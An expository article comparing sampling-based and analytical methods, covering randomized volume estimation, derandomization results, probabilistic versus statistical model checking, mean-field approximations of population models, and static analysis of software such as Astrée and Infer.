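For the 20-dimensional cube of side 2, the sequence of bodies starts with the ball of radius 1 inside it and ends with the whole cube. Each further body is the part of the cube within a certain distance of the centre. Increasing that distance by a factor of 2^(1/20), or about 3.5%, at most doubles the volume. The cube's corners are √20, or about 4.5, from its centre, so 44 steps are enough. Using 4,400 independent points per step keeps the final relative error to about 10% at most and takes about 190,000 points in total, instead of 4 billion. This calculation is similar to the one for the alarm with three conditions, but it does not require independence, because each factor is the share of one body that lies inside the previous one.

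The remaining difficulty is drawing random points from each body. The algorithm uses a random walk that proposes a small step in a random direction, takes the step if the oracle returns "inside", and otherwise stays put. After enough steps, the walk is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the body. In a body shaped like a dumbbell, the walk could take exponentially long to find the narrow passage between the two ends. Convex bodies have no such bottleneck. In *The Mixing Rate of Markov Chains, an Isoperimetric Inequality*, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits proved an inequality that quantifies this, and used it to simplify the algorithm and reduce its running time.

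The original algorithm needed about d²³ oracle queries in d dimensions. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) reduced this to about d⁷ for a fixed relative error. If we ignore constants and logarithms, d⁷ is fewer queries than plain sampling needs for the ball in the cube once d reaches about 24. Later algorithms need roughly d³ or d⁴ queries.

### The limit on deterministic methods with an oracle

No deterministic algorithm that uses only the oracle can match this. Suppose the algorithm makes N queries and the oracle responds to each as if the body were a ball of radius 1. The body could be the whole ball or the convex hull of the query points in the ball (the smallest convex body containing them). Because the algorithm is deterministic, it would make the same queries and give the same answer for both.

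The two volumes are very different. For each query point in the ball, draw a smaller ball that has the line from the centre to that point as its diameter. A short calculation shows that these smaller balls cover the whole convex hull. Each has a radius of at most ½, and so at most 1/2ᵈ of the original ball's volume, which means that the hull has at most N/2ᵈ of it. In a hundred dimensions, after a trillion queries, the two possible volumes still differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. Any answer is therefore wrong by a factor of at least 10⁹ for one of the bodies. (The hull might be flat, but adding 200 fixed points to it prevents that and hardly changes the figures.)

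György Elekes found this argument, and Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi strengthened the bound in *Computing the Volume is Difficult* (1987). Any deterministic algorithm that makes polynomially many queries misestimates the volume of some bodies by a factor of about (d/log d)^(d/2). With constants set to one, that is about 10⁶⁷ in a hundred dimensions. The bound holds even if the oracle also supplies, for each outside point, a flat surface separating it from the body.

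This argument doesn't apply to the random walk, for the same reason that Bakhvalov's doesn't apply to random points. Randomness therefore provably saves an exponential amount of work for convex volume. But this result compares black-box methods with and without random queries. It assumes that the algorithm cannot read a description of the body, so it places no limit on methods that analyze one.

A description of a body can make its volume trivial to compute. Consider the points in the 20-dimensional unit cube whose coordinates are in increasing order. All 20! orderings are equally likely, so the volume is exactly 1/20!, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the description fixes the order of only some pairs of coordinates, the volume is the number of orderings compatible with it, divided by 20!. Counting those orderings is #P-complete in general, so exact volume is hard to compute even from a description.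 *Dispersion of Mass and the Complexity of Randomized Algorithms II* (Rademacher and Vempala, 2007) also mentions bodies with flat faces whose volume is a fraction with a denominator exponentially longer than the description, so even writing down the answer takes exponential time. Neither obstacle rules out a good deterministic approximation.

### Weitz's deterministic count

In 2006 Dror Weitz found such an approximation for a different problem, counting the independent sets in a graph. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. If no vertex has more than five neighbours, Weitz's algorithm approximates the number of independent sets in polynomial time without random choices.

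If a random independent set is empty with probability q, the graph has 1/q independent sets. The probability q is a product of n factors, one per vertex: the chance that the first vertex is absent from the set, the chance that the second is absent if the first is, and so on. A vertex can be in the set only if its neighbours are not, so its probability depends on theirs, which depend on their other neighbours. To estimate each factor, the algorithm follows these dependencies outwards for a limited number of levels, then puts in an arbitrary value and works back.

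The result is accurate if the effect of the arbitrary value fades on the way back. In a graph that branches like a tree, a vertex with k neighbours further out has odds r = 1/(1 + s)ᵏ of being in the set, where s is the odds for each of those neighbours. Near the value where r and s are equal, an error in s shrinks at each level if every vertex has three neighbours (so k = 2), where it is multiplied by 0.64, or five, where it is multiplied by 0.98. With six neighbours, the error grows because it is multiplied by 1.11 at each level.

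Random walks fail at the same point. On some graphs with six neighbours per vertex, typical independent sets fall into two very different groups, and a walk that changes one vertex at a time takes exponentially long to cross between them. Allan Sly and Nike Sun later proved that no polynomial-time method, random or not, can approximate the count for all such graphs, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. In this problem, both methods depend on distant vertices having little influence on each other, and both fail when that influence becomes strong.

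Below the threshold, the running times of the two methods still differ greatly. With three neighbours per vertex, Weitz's method takes about n^2.5/ε^1.5 steps, by a rough calculation from the rates above, and random walks take about n²/ε², ignoring logarithms, so analysis is faster only if the acceptable error ε is below about 1/n. With five neighbours, the number of paths quadruples at each level while the error falls by only 2%. The running time of Weitz's method is still polynomial, but it grows roughly as the 70th power of n/ε, so the random walk is the only practical choice.

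### Does efficient computation need randomness at all?

Weitz's algorithm removes the need for randomness in one problem. Complexity theorists have also asked whether randomness can be removed from every efficient algorithm. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Repeating such an algorithm about a hundred times and taking the majority answer brings the error probability below one in a thousand.

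Random testing can save a lot of work when checking whether two algebraic formulas are equivalent. Multiplying out (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₁₀₀ + y₁₀₀) gives 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many to compare one by one. But if two formulas of degree 100 differ, they agree on at most 1% of points whose coordinates come from a set of 10,000 numbers, so three random tests miss the difference with probability at most one in a million. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best known deterministic algorithms for the general problem took exponential time.

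Most theorists nevertheless expect P = BPP, because of an argument that Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson published in 1997. Suppose some problem solvable in exponential time is so hard that only circuits of exponential size can solve it. Its answers then look random to any much smaller computation, and a pseudorandom generator can use them to stretch a short seed of truly random bits into a long string. An efficient algorithm that behaved noticeably differently on these strings than on random ones could be turned into a small circuit for the hard problem, which by assumption does not exist. The seed needs a constant multiple of log n bits, so there are only polynomially many seeds. Running the algorithm on the string from each seed and taking the majority answer removes the randomness.

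On the same assumption, deterministic polynomial-time approximations exist for the permanent and for the volume of any body with an explicit description. This does not contradict Bárány and Füredi. The generator works only for bodies whose description length is within a certain limit, and it uses more points than that limit. The convex hull in their argument is built from the query points, so its description exceeds the limit.

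The resulting algorithm is deterministic, but using it is hardly reasoning about the system, because it still runs the system on many inputs and tallies the results. It differs from Monte Carlo only in taking the inputs from a fixed list. With a 40-bit seed, it needs about 10¹² runs, whereas a hundred random runs would leave a negligible chance of error. P = BPP would mean that doing without randomness adds at most polynomial overhead, not that it saves computation.

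The assumption about hard problems and its consequence both remain unproved. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) described P versus BPP as unsolved in July 2026, and no proof had appeared by early December.

### L = BPL

The corresponding question about memory is whether two classes of yes-or-no problems, L and BPL, are equal, and it has been proved that they are. L contains the problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n, which is enough to hold a few positions in the input but not a copy of it. BPL contains the problems that an algorithm making random choices can solve with the same amount of memory. Hoza's *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* surveys years of partial progress towards a proof. OpenAI published one in October 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports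 that a version for the proof checker Lean followed. Aaronson calls the statement one of the great conjectures about removing randomness "short of P=BPP".

A typical BPL problem is to estimate the probability that a random walk on a graph with n vertices is at a particular vertex after n steps. Simulating the walk takes very little memory, because the program stores only the current vertex, the number of steps and a tally. A deterministic program can instead calculate the probabilities of all n vertices after each step in turn, which takes polynomial time but requires storing n numbers. The new theorem shows that a deterministic program can solve the problem using only a constant multiple of the simulation's memory.

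Multiplying a program's memory by a constant can greatly increase its running time. A program with 20 bits of memory can pass through about a million states before repeating one, and a program with 40 bits can pass through about a trillion. L = BPL therefore does not show that calculating the walk's probabilities is faster than simulating it. Deterministic polynomial-time methods for calculating them existed long before.

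An algorithm can sometimes do without randomness and lose almost no speed. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Theorists had long known a randomised algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, while the best deterministic method took very slightly longer. In November 2026, Aaronson reports, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song matched the randomised algorithm's speed with a deterministic one whose main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their algorithm works only for spanning trees, and general theorems about randomness do not provide such fast algorithms for other problems. Anyone who wants an analysis that takes less computation than sampling therefore has to find a usable regularity in the particular system, as researchers have also tried to do for random formulas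 and random matrices.

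## Stochastic models: more states favour simulation, larger populations can favour equations

The random walk on a graph, which a program can either simulate or calculate, is a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Engineers use Markov chains to model queues, networks and machine breakdowns, and epidemiologists use them to model outbreaks. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as a chain gains components, each with its own condition to track. But if a chain grows by gaining identical members, a simple equation may describe it better the larger it gets.

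### Calculating with every state

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a chain has some stated property, such as failing within a certain time. Consider a machine that is good, worn or failed. Each hour, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.1. A worn machine fails with probability 0.2, becomes good again with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays worn. Let g(k) and w(k) be the chances of failure within k hours, starting from good and from worn. Splitting the cases by what happens in the first hour gives

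g(k + 1) = 0.9·g(k) + 0.1·w(k), w(k + 1) = 0.2 + 0.3·g(k) + 0.5·w(k).

Both chances are zero for k = 0. Three rounds of this calculation give 4.8% for a good machine and 35.6% for a worn one. The method uses no random numbers and finds the answer for every starting state at once. Each round takes about one multiplication per possible transition.

In many models, transitions can happen at any moment, at given rates. Uniformisation turns such a chain into the hourly kind by using a clock that ticks at random, at a rate q at least as high as the fastest rate at which the chain leaves any state. At each tick the chain either moves or stays put. The number of ticks in time t has a Poisson distribution with mean q·t, so the tool computes the answer for each number of ticks and averages the answers with Poisson weights. If M is the number of possible transitions, this takes roughly q·t·M multiplications.

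Extra accuracy takes very little extra work, because Poisson probabilities fall off quickly. With q·t = 1,000, ignoring everything after about 1,150 ticks leaves an error of one in a million. Stopping at about 1,210 instead reduces the error to one in ten billion. Sampling would need 100 million times as many runs to reduce its error by the same factor.

The number of states is a much greater problem. PRISM's developers report results from this widely used probabilistic model checker for a server that visits N stations in turn, each with room for one waiting message. A state records where the server is, whether it is serving, and which stations have a message, so there are 3N·2ᴺ⁻¹ states. The last column of the table shows how long PRISM took to find the lowest probability that the server reaches station 1 within five average service times of the station becoming full.

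| Stations | States | Ordinary table of transitions | Calculation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 12 KB | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 15,360 | 1.2 MB | 1.8 seconds |
| 15 | 737,280 | 81 MB | 2.4 minutes |
| 20 | 31,457,280 | 4.1 GB | 2.3 hours |

PRISM needed 1,299 rounds in every case, so the increase comes entirely from the work per round. Thirty stations would have 48 billion states, and storing one number for each would take almost 400 GB.

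Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem. A system of n components, each with k possible conditions, can have kⁿ states. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) points out that state explosion affects probabilistic questions more than yes-or-no ones. A tool that only checks whether a system can reach a bad state can often generate states as it goes, whereas a probabilistic tool has to keep the entire state space in memory, along with many numerical values.

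### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates random runs of the chain, checks the property on each run and counts how often it holds. The simulator reads the model's description and stores only the current state, which takes 25 bits for the system with twenty stations. PRISM also has a simulator, which PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* recommends for very large models where the usual calculation is infeasible.

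A tester can fix the number of runs in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate a probability to within e, except with probability δ, it is enough to make

N = ln(2/δ)/(2e²)

runs. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs. An error of 0.0001 takes about 184 million. These numbers are the same for ten states or 10³⁰.

The bound is somewhat conservative. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 runs for the first case. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from exact binomial probabilities, always lies inside Hoeffding's. It also shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval shrinks at the best possible rate in the worst case, so a better interval can reduce the number of runs only by a constant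 factor.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires outcomes with known limits, which probabilities have but waiting times and repair costs may not. If one run in a million has an enormous cost, thousands of ordinary runs can produce an average that appears precise but is badly wrong. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) therefore looks for ways to derive limits on such quantities from the model, so that sampling can give a valid guarantee for an average cost. Determining how many runs are enough then requires some white-box knowledge.

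Often the tester only wants to know whether a probability is above or below some limit. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, checks after each run whether there is enough evidence to answer. Suppose the limit is 0.5, either answer is acceptable if the true value is between 0.495 and 0.505, and the chance of a wrong answer outside that range must be at most 1%. The test tracks the probability of the results so far if the true value were 0.495, divided by their probability if it were 0.505. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.495/0.505, and each failure multiplies it by 0.505/0.495. The test stops when the ratio passes 99 or 1/99, which happens when the numbers of successes and failures differ by 230.

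If the true probability is 0.9, the lead of successes over failures grows by 0.8 per run on average, so the test takes about 290 runs. At 0.6 it takes about 1,150. At exactly 0.5, neither successes nor failures tend to build a lead, and the test takes about 53,000 runs on average. A test with a number of runs fixed in advance would need about 54,000 whatever the true probability.

### The two methods on the same models

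In *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004), Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues built Wald's test into PRISM and compared it with uniformisation on three models from earlier research. The models were a pair of queues in series, each with room for n messages; the polling system; and a cluster of 2n workstations that break down and wait for repair. The number of states grows as n² for the queues and the cluster, and as n·2ⁿ for the polling system. They used a 500 MHz Pentium III with a memory limit of 700 MB.

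Memory was the first limit on the calculation. PRISM stored the transitions compactly but needed three lists with one number per state. At 8 bytes per number, those lists limited it to about 31 million states, and in practice the limit was about 27 million. Simulation never ran out of memory, even on far larger models.

Calculation time grew in proportion to the number of states, while simulation time depended on the number and length of the runs, not directly on the number of states. In the cluster, the true probability stayed far from the limit of 0.1, and the test needed about 400 runs at every size. In the polling system, the time per run levelled off as the system grew, because more stations did not mean more events per hour. The queues were less favourable to simulation because messages arrived at a rate proportional to n, so each run took longer in larger systems. Even there, simulation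 time grew only as n, compared with n² for the calculation.

Longer time horizons sometimes reversed the result. Both methods generally take time proportional to the horizon, but a chain often reaches equilibrium, after which further rounds of the calculation change nothing. PRISM can detect this and stop. This gave the calculation a clear advantage over long periods in the queues, because the simulator still had to generate every event.

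For the polling system with ten stations and 15,360 states, Younes and colleagues also found that simulation and calculation took equal time when the error probabilities were one in ten billion and the margin was about 0.0002 on either side of the limit. By Wald's formula, a test this strict takes about 29,000 runs if nearly all of them succeed. The looser settings in the example above take only 230 runs, so simulation gives a rough answer faster even on this fairly small chain. But if the true probability is very near the limit, the looser test needs 53,000 runs, and the calculation can be faster.

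Younes and colleagues concluded that simulation is a good first choice while engineers are still changing a design, though many had considered it a last resort. They recommended calculation when very high accuracy is needed.

The two methods can also be combined. In one example, a robot had to reach the corner of a grid in time with probability at least 0.9, while always having at least a 50% chance of contacting its base soon. Sampling alone would require a separate test of the second condition at each state the robot passes through. Uniformisation gives the chance of contact for all states in one calculation, so Younes and colleagues used it for that condition and sampled the robot's paths to test the full requirement. On larger grids, this was faster than calculating everything.

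Neither simulation nor numerical methods can answer every question about these systems. Simulation works just as well when waiting times don't follow the exponential distribution that uniformisation requires. It can also run on a black box or a system with infinitely many states, as *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) notes. But it needs a probability for every choice in the system, so if a model leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a scheduler serves its customers, there is no single distribution to sample from. Numerical methods can instead calculate the worst case over all possible schedulers.

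### Compact descriptions and symmetry

A system with an enormous number of states may have a short description, and some tools calculate directly with that description. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) did this for circuits with more than 10²⁰ states, at a time when methods that listed states one by one could handle at most about 10⁸.

They represented sets of states with binary decision diagrams. Each diagram checks the bits of a state in a fixed order, branching on each bit's value, and ends at "yes" if the state is in the set and "no" if it isn't. Branches that lead to the same decisions share the rest of the diagram. For example, the set of states in which two 32-bit numbers are equal needs only about a hundred nodes if the diagram checks the numbers in pairs of corresponding bits, because it only has to record whether all pairs so far have agreed. If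 it checks the whole of the first number before the second, it needs more than four billion nodes, because each possible first number needs a separate branch.

Burch and colleagues checked that a simple processor pipeline carried out its instructions correctly. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The size of its diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, because a fixed number of signals passed from each bit position to the next. An 8-bit version took 42,000 nodes and 22 minutes. If the processor could also multiply, information would pass between many bit positions and the diagram would quickly become unmanageable. How well the method works therefore depends on the circuit's structure, and Burch and colleagues say it does not improve the worst case.

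Probabilities are harder to compress than sets. PRISM's diagrams store the transitions of the twenty-station system in 65 KB instead of 4.1 GB, because only a few different rates occur and they follow a regular pattern. The answers are less regular, since nearly every state can have its own probability. When PRISM used diagrams for these numbers too, each round took 4.8 seconds for 16 stations, against 0.26 seconds with an ordinary list. Diagrams are still very fast on the same system if the question requires no numbers. PRISM took about 0.2 seconds to verify that the server is certain to attend to station 1 eventually once that station is full. Computing the probability that this happens within five service times took 2.3 hours.

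Developers of these tools are still trying to raise the limit. The joint probabilities of n components form a tensor, an array with one axis per component, and *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies tensor methods to chains that run for a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) is about Storm, another model checker. When a chain has no usable regularity, even a thousandfold improvement in speed lets a tool handle only about ten more components with two conditions each.

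Symmetry can remove the exponential growth. A hundred machines that are each working or broken have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, but if the machines are identical and only the number of broken ones matters, 101 states are enough. More generally, a tool can merge any states that have the same future probabilities, a technique called bisimulation minimisation. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) argues that real systems are generally too large, unpredictable and varied for such techniques to work.

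### Importance sampling and splitting

Rare events shift the balance towards calculation. Uniformisation can find a probability of one in a million with a few extra rounds, while plain simulation needs 100 million runs to estimate it to within 10%. Two techniques use some knowledge of the chain to reduce the number of runs needed.

A queue starts with one customer. At each step, it gains one customer with probability 1/3 or loses one with probability 2/3. The probability that it reaches 20 customers before it empties is 1/(2²⁰ − 1), just under one in a million.

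For importance sampling, we can swap the two probabilities so that the queue reaches 20 in about half of all runs. Each step up is now twice as likely as in the original model, and each step down is half as likely. A run from 1 to 20 has exactly 19 more steps up than down, so each successful run gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁹. The estimate is the share of successful runs multiplied by 2⁻¹⁹. Because that share is near one half, 100 runs are enough for a 10% error.

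Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and starts new runs from the levels that earlier runs reached. The simulator starts a few thousand runs at a queue length of 1 and records the share that reach 2 before the queue is empty. It then does the same from 2 to 3, and so on up to 20. The product of the 19 shares estimates the probability of reaching 20. A 10% error requires about 2,100 runs per stage, or 39,000 short runs in total. The volume algorithm with nested bodies uses the same method. In a more complicated chain, what happens next depends on more than the level, so the simulator has to restart from the states in which earlier runs arrived at each level.

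Importance sampling takes fewer runs here, but only if the simulation's probabilities are changed in the right way. The right change is known for a queue, but in a system with many components it may be as hard to find as the probability being estimated. The cross-entropy method, which the 2012 paper applies to statistical model checking, searches for it by simulating with provisional rates, adjusting them to make the successful runs more typical, and repeating.

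Importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a system can fail in two ways and the new rates make only one of them common. The sampled runs will probably all fail in that way, with similar weights, and the estimate will omit the other kind of failure. Splitting has a similar weakness if the levels measure progress towards only one kind of failure. Researchers have also tried importance sampling on language models, which have far more possible inputs.

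### From counts to a differential equation

If a system consists of many identical members, counting how many are in each condition, rather than tracking each one, reduces the number of states but may leave too many for exact calculation. For example, if each of a million people is susceptible, infected or recovered, the counts can combine in about 5 × 10¹¹ ways. A differential equation can replace the Markov chain for such systems.

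Consider an infection from which people recover after a week on average, with no immunity afterwards. Each infected person has two contacts a week, on average, close enough to infect a susceptible person. If a proportion x of N people is infected, a share 1 − x of these contacts is with susceptible people. There are then on average 2x(1 − x)·N infections and x·N recoveries a week. If we ignore the randomness, x changes at the rate

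dx/dt = 2x(1 − x) − x.

The two terms balance at x = 1/2, so the equation predicts that half of the population will be infected in the long run. Because N has cancelled out, a computer can solve the equation over a simulated year in a few thousand operations, whether it describes a village or a country.

Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that this replacement is legitimate for a wide class of population models. As N grows, the proportions in the random system stay closer to the solution of the equation over any fixed period, if they start close to it. The difference in a typical run is of order 1/√N. Physicists call such an equation a mean-field approximation, because each member responds to the average state of the others. Neural networks have comparable limits as their layers become wider.

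Suppose half the population is infected at the start and we want the average proportion infected a year later. The table compares three methods. The first applies uniformisation to the N + 1 possible numbers of infected people, and the second runs enough simulations for a typical error of 0.1 percentage points.

| | 100 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation over all counts | 2 million multiplications | 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications |
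| Simulation | 26 million events | 52 million events |
| Differential equation | a few thousand operations | a few thousand operations |
| Error of the equation | 1.07 points | 0.0001 points |

For 100 people, the exact calculation takes less work than simulation, and the equation isn't accurate enough. For a million people, the exact calculation is impractical, but the equation is almost perfectly accurate and by far the best method.

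The total computing time for simulation stays about the same as the population N grows, until a single run is enough, and then grows with N. A run for a million people has 10,000 times as many events as a run for 100 people, but the results vary much less. The standard deviation of the proportion infected is about 7 percentage points with 100 people and 0.07 with a million, so the same target error e requires about 5,000 runs in the first case and only one in the second. In the formula for total computing time, T·s²/e², the time per run T grows in proportion to N while the variance s² shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so their product stays the same.

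The equation's growing advantage is therefore mainly in accuracy. Its error in the average proportion is about 1/N here, and the variance between runs is about 1/(2N), so simulation needs about N/2 runs to match the equation's accuracy. That means 50 runs for 100 people and 500,000 runs of 52 million events each for a million people. Someone who only needs the proportion to within about one percentage point can simulate either population fairly easily.

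### Correcting the equation for smaller populations

Part of the equation's error is systematic and can be calculated. Infections depend on x(1 − x), and if x fluctuates around its mean m with variance v, the average of x(1 − x) is m(1 − m) − v. Fluctuations therefore lower the average number of infections, and the equation leaves out this effect.

The size of v follows from a balance. Near x = 1/2 there are about N infections and recoveries a week in total, and each changes x by 1/N. Together they add N·(1/N)² = 1/N to the variance each week. Meanwhile, x tends to return to its equilibrium, which removes variance at a rate of 2v. The two rates are equal when v = 1/(2N). Putting this into 2(m(1 − m) − v) = m gives, to a good approximation,

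m = 1/2 − 1/N.

For 100 people, the corrected figure is 49% and the true average is 48.93%, so the correction reduces the error from 1.07 percentage points to 0.07. Matching that accuracy by sampling would take about 10,000 runs.

Nicolas Gast and Benny Van Houdt introduced this kind of correction in 2017 as the refined mean-field approximation. It adds a term V/N to the equation's solution, where V comes from further equations that don't involve N. *Refined Mean Field Analysis of the Gossip Shuffle Protocol* (2020) says the correction accounts for the variance as well as the mean, and reports that it is considerably better than the plain equation for medium-sized populations.

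The correction matters most when the quantity of interest depends on a small count. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) studies ten wireless sensors whose response time is a ratio with such a count in its denominator. The average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. If a count is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2, but the average of its reciprocal is 2/3, not 1/2. In one case, the simulated response time was almost 50% longer than the plain equation predicted, and the corrected prediction was much closer. Correcting the counts and then taking their ratio could give a very different result from correcting the ratio directly.

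*Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) applies the equations to systems in which every member has its own rates. There is then a variable for each condition of each member, so the number of equations grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially. The plain equations have an error of order 1/n and can be poor for populations of about 10 to 50. The refined version has an error of order 1/n², and in theory a further correction would reduce it to order 1/n³. But tracking how every pair of members varies together takes on the order of n² numbers, so the corrected analysis no longer takes a fixed amount of computation as n grows. Each member must also have only a weak influence on the others, because random variation in one member does not average out if everyone else's condition depends on that member.

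### Small counts, several equilibria and long times

A large population does not make the equation reliable if the group that matters is small. Suppose one person in a population of a million is infected at the start. The equation predicts that the infection will spread until half of the population has it. In the random system, that person's next event is an infection with probability 2/3 and a recovery with probability 1/3. Let r be the probability that a line of infection starting from one person dies out. Then r = 1/3 + (2/3)·r², because after an infection both people's lines have to die out. The relevant solution is r = 1/2, so there is an even chance that no epidemic follows. With ten initial cases, the chance that all ten lines die out is one in 1,024. Kurtz's theorem still holds, because it concerns proportions over a fixed period, and during the first weeks the proportion infected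 is close to zero whether or not the infection dies out. Epidemiologists can simulate until there are a few hundred cases and then switch to the equation.

Some equations have several equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the solution approaches. For example, suppose each person in a population asks three random people, once a day on average, which of two products they use, and adopts the majority's choice. An even split is an equilibrium of the equation for this system, but an unstable one, because any small majority tends to grow. If 51% start with the first product, the equation predicts that everyone will end up using it. With 100 people, random changes in the first few days are large enough for the other product to win about 44% of the time, by a calculation similar to the one for v. With a million people, this practically never happens. If the split starts exactly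 even, the equation predicts that it will stay even, but in a population of any size, each product is actually equally likely to win. The average over many runs would still be 50%, as the equation predicts, although almost every run ends near 0% or 100%.

Even a single stable equilibrium can be misleading over very long times. The epidemic equation predicts that half of the population will stay infected indefinitely. In the random system, the outbreak eventually ends, because at some point everyone who is infected happens to recover before infecting anyone else. Starting with half infected, this takes about 68 weeks on average for 20 people and about 2.4 million years for 100. It is practical to check the first figure by plain simulation, but not the second, which comes from solving the chain for the number of infected people exactly.

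## Software: static analysis and proof against testing and fuzzing

A computer program also moves between states, but it has far too many for a model checker to list. A program with 1,000 bytes of memory has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible memory contents. Programmers measure size in lines of code, and a large company may have 100 million of them. Static analysis means working out what a program can do from its code, without running it. The aim is usually to rule out specific errors, such as dividing by zero or reading memory outside an array.

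### Intervals in place of values

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of static analysis called abstract interpretation. The analyser steps through the program as a computer would, but each variable holds a description of a set of values instead of one value. The simplest description is an interval. The table shows what an analyser computes for a five-line program.

| Line | Statement | Interval computed | True range |
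|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = any whole number from 0 to 10 | x: 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | y = 2·x + 1 | y: 1 to 21 | 1 to 21 |
| 3 | a = 100 / y | a: 4.8 to 100 | 4.8 to 100 |
| 4 | z = y − x | z: −9 to 21 | 1 to 11 |
| 5 | b = 100 / z | alarm: z may be 0 | 9.1 to 100 |

At line 3, the interval for y does not contain zero, so the division is safe in every run. For each operation, the analyser has a rule that gives an interval containing every result the operation could produce from values in the starting intervals. So if the real values lie within their intervals before a line, they also do after it, and by induction they do throughout every run. A tester would need 11 runs to cover all the inputs here, and a billion if x could be anything up to a billion, but the analysis would still take five steps.

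The alarm at line 5 is false. For line 4 the analyser subtracts the largest x from the smallest y, which gives 1 − 10 = −9, although y is never 1 when x is 10. Intervals don't record how two variables depend on each other. Merging branches also causes false alarms. If one branch sets a variable to −1 and the other sets it to 1, the merged interval runs from −1 to 1 and includes zero.

Loops need one more rule, called widening. Suppose i starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it as long as i is below 1,000. The analyser goes round the loop and gets the intervals 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on. It would need a thousand rounds to finish, so after a round or two it replaces the upper limit with infinity. One more round applies the loop's condition and brings the limit back to 1,000. The work is the same for a loop that runs a billion times. In less regular loops, the limit may stay at infinity and cause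 more false alarms.

A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that an analyser that always finishes and misses no errors must raise false alarms on some programs. More detailed descriptions of the variables reduce the number of false alarms. For example, an analyser can also bound the sum and difference of every pair of variables. Here y − x equals x + 1, so the analyser finds that it is between 1 and 11 and raises no alarm. With n variables there are up to about 2n² such bounds, and tightening them all takes on the order of n³ operations. For 10,000 variables that is about a trillion operations, which the analyser may have to repeat at many points in the program.

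Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and their colleagues built for flight software, avoids this by tracking such relations only within small groups of variables. In 2003 the group applied it to the primary flight control program of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of C. The analyser they started from had raised about 1,200 false alarms. They studied the causes and added descriptions suited to this kind of program, such as ellipses that bound the values in a digital filter, which reduced the number to 11 and later to zero. The final analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and proved that no input could cause a run-time error such as an overflow or a division by zero. The program was easier to analyse because it had no recursion and allocated no memory while running. The total effort also includes the months that experts spent adapting the analyser.

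### Path explosion

Symbolic execution avoids false alarms by analyzing each path through the program separately. It runs the program with symbols for inputs and collects the conditions under which each path is taken. At line 5 of the example, z is the expression x + 1, and a constraint solver finds that x + 1 cannot equal 0 while x is between 0 and 10, so there is no alarm. If there were an error, the solver would supply an input that triggers it.

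This precision takes much more computation in longer programs. Fifty consecutive two-way if-statements can produce 2⁵⁰ paths, about 10¹⁵. A loop that runs a thousand times with one such choice inside can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Interval analysis merges the two branches after each if-statement, so fifty if-statements take only fifty merges, but the merging causes the false alarms described above. In practice, symbolic execution tools explore as many paths as time allows, so they are a careful way of choosing tests rather than a proof.

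Procedures, the named blocks of code that make up a program, multiply the work in the same way. Suppose thirty procedures form a chain in which each calls the next one twice. An analyser that follows every call separately has to analyse the last procedure 2²⁹ (about 537 million) times.

### One summary per procedure

A compositional analyser instead analyses each procedure once and stores a summary of what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. When another procedure calls this one, the analyser uses the summary rather than analysing the code again. The chain of thirty procedures then takes thirty analyses. If procedures and their summaries stay about the same size as the program grows, the total work grows in proportion to the number of lines. After a change, the analyser needs to reanalyse only the altered procedure and, if its summary is different, its callers.

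Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues describe two such analysers in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). One, Infer, covered tens of millions of lines of mobile and server code. It reported an error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a procedure could return null, meaning no valid address, and its caller used the result without checking. The null came from several calls further down, and the full explanation had 61 steps, but Infer needed only that procedure's summary, which listed null among the possible results. For null values, data races and security problems, more than half of the bugs Facebook's engineers fixed involved several procedures, so an analyser that looked at each procedure alone would have missed them.

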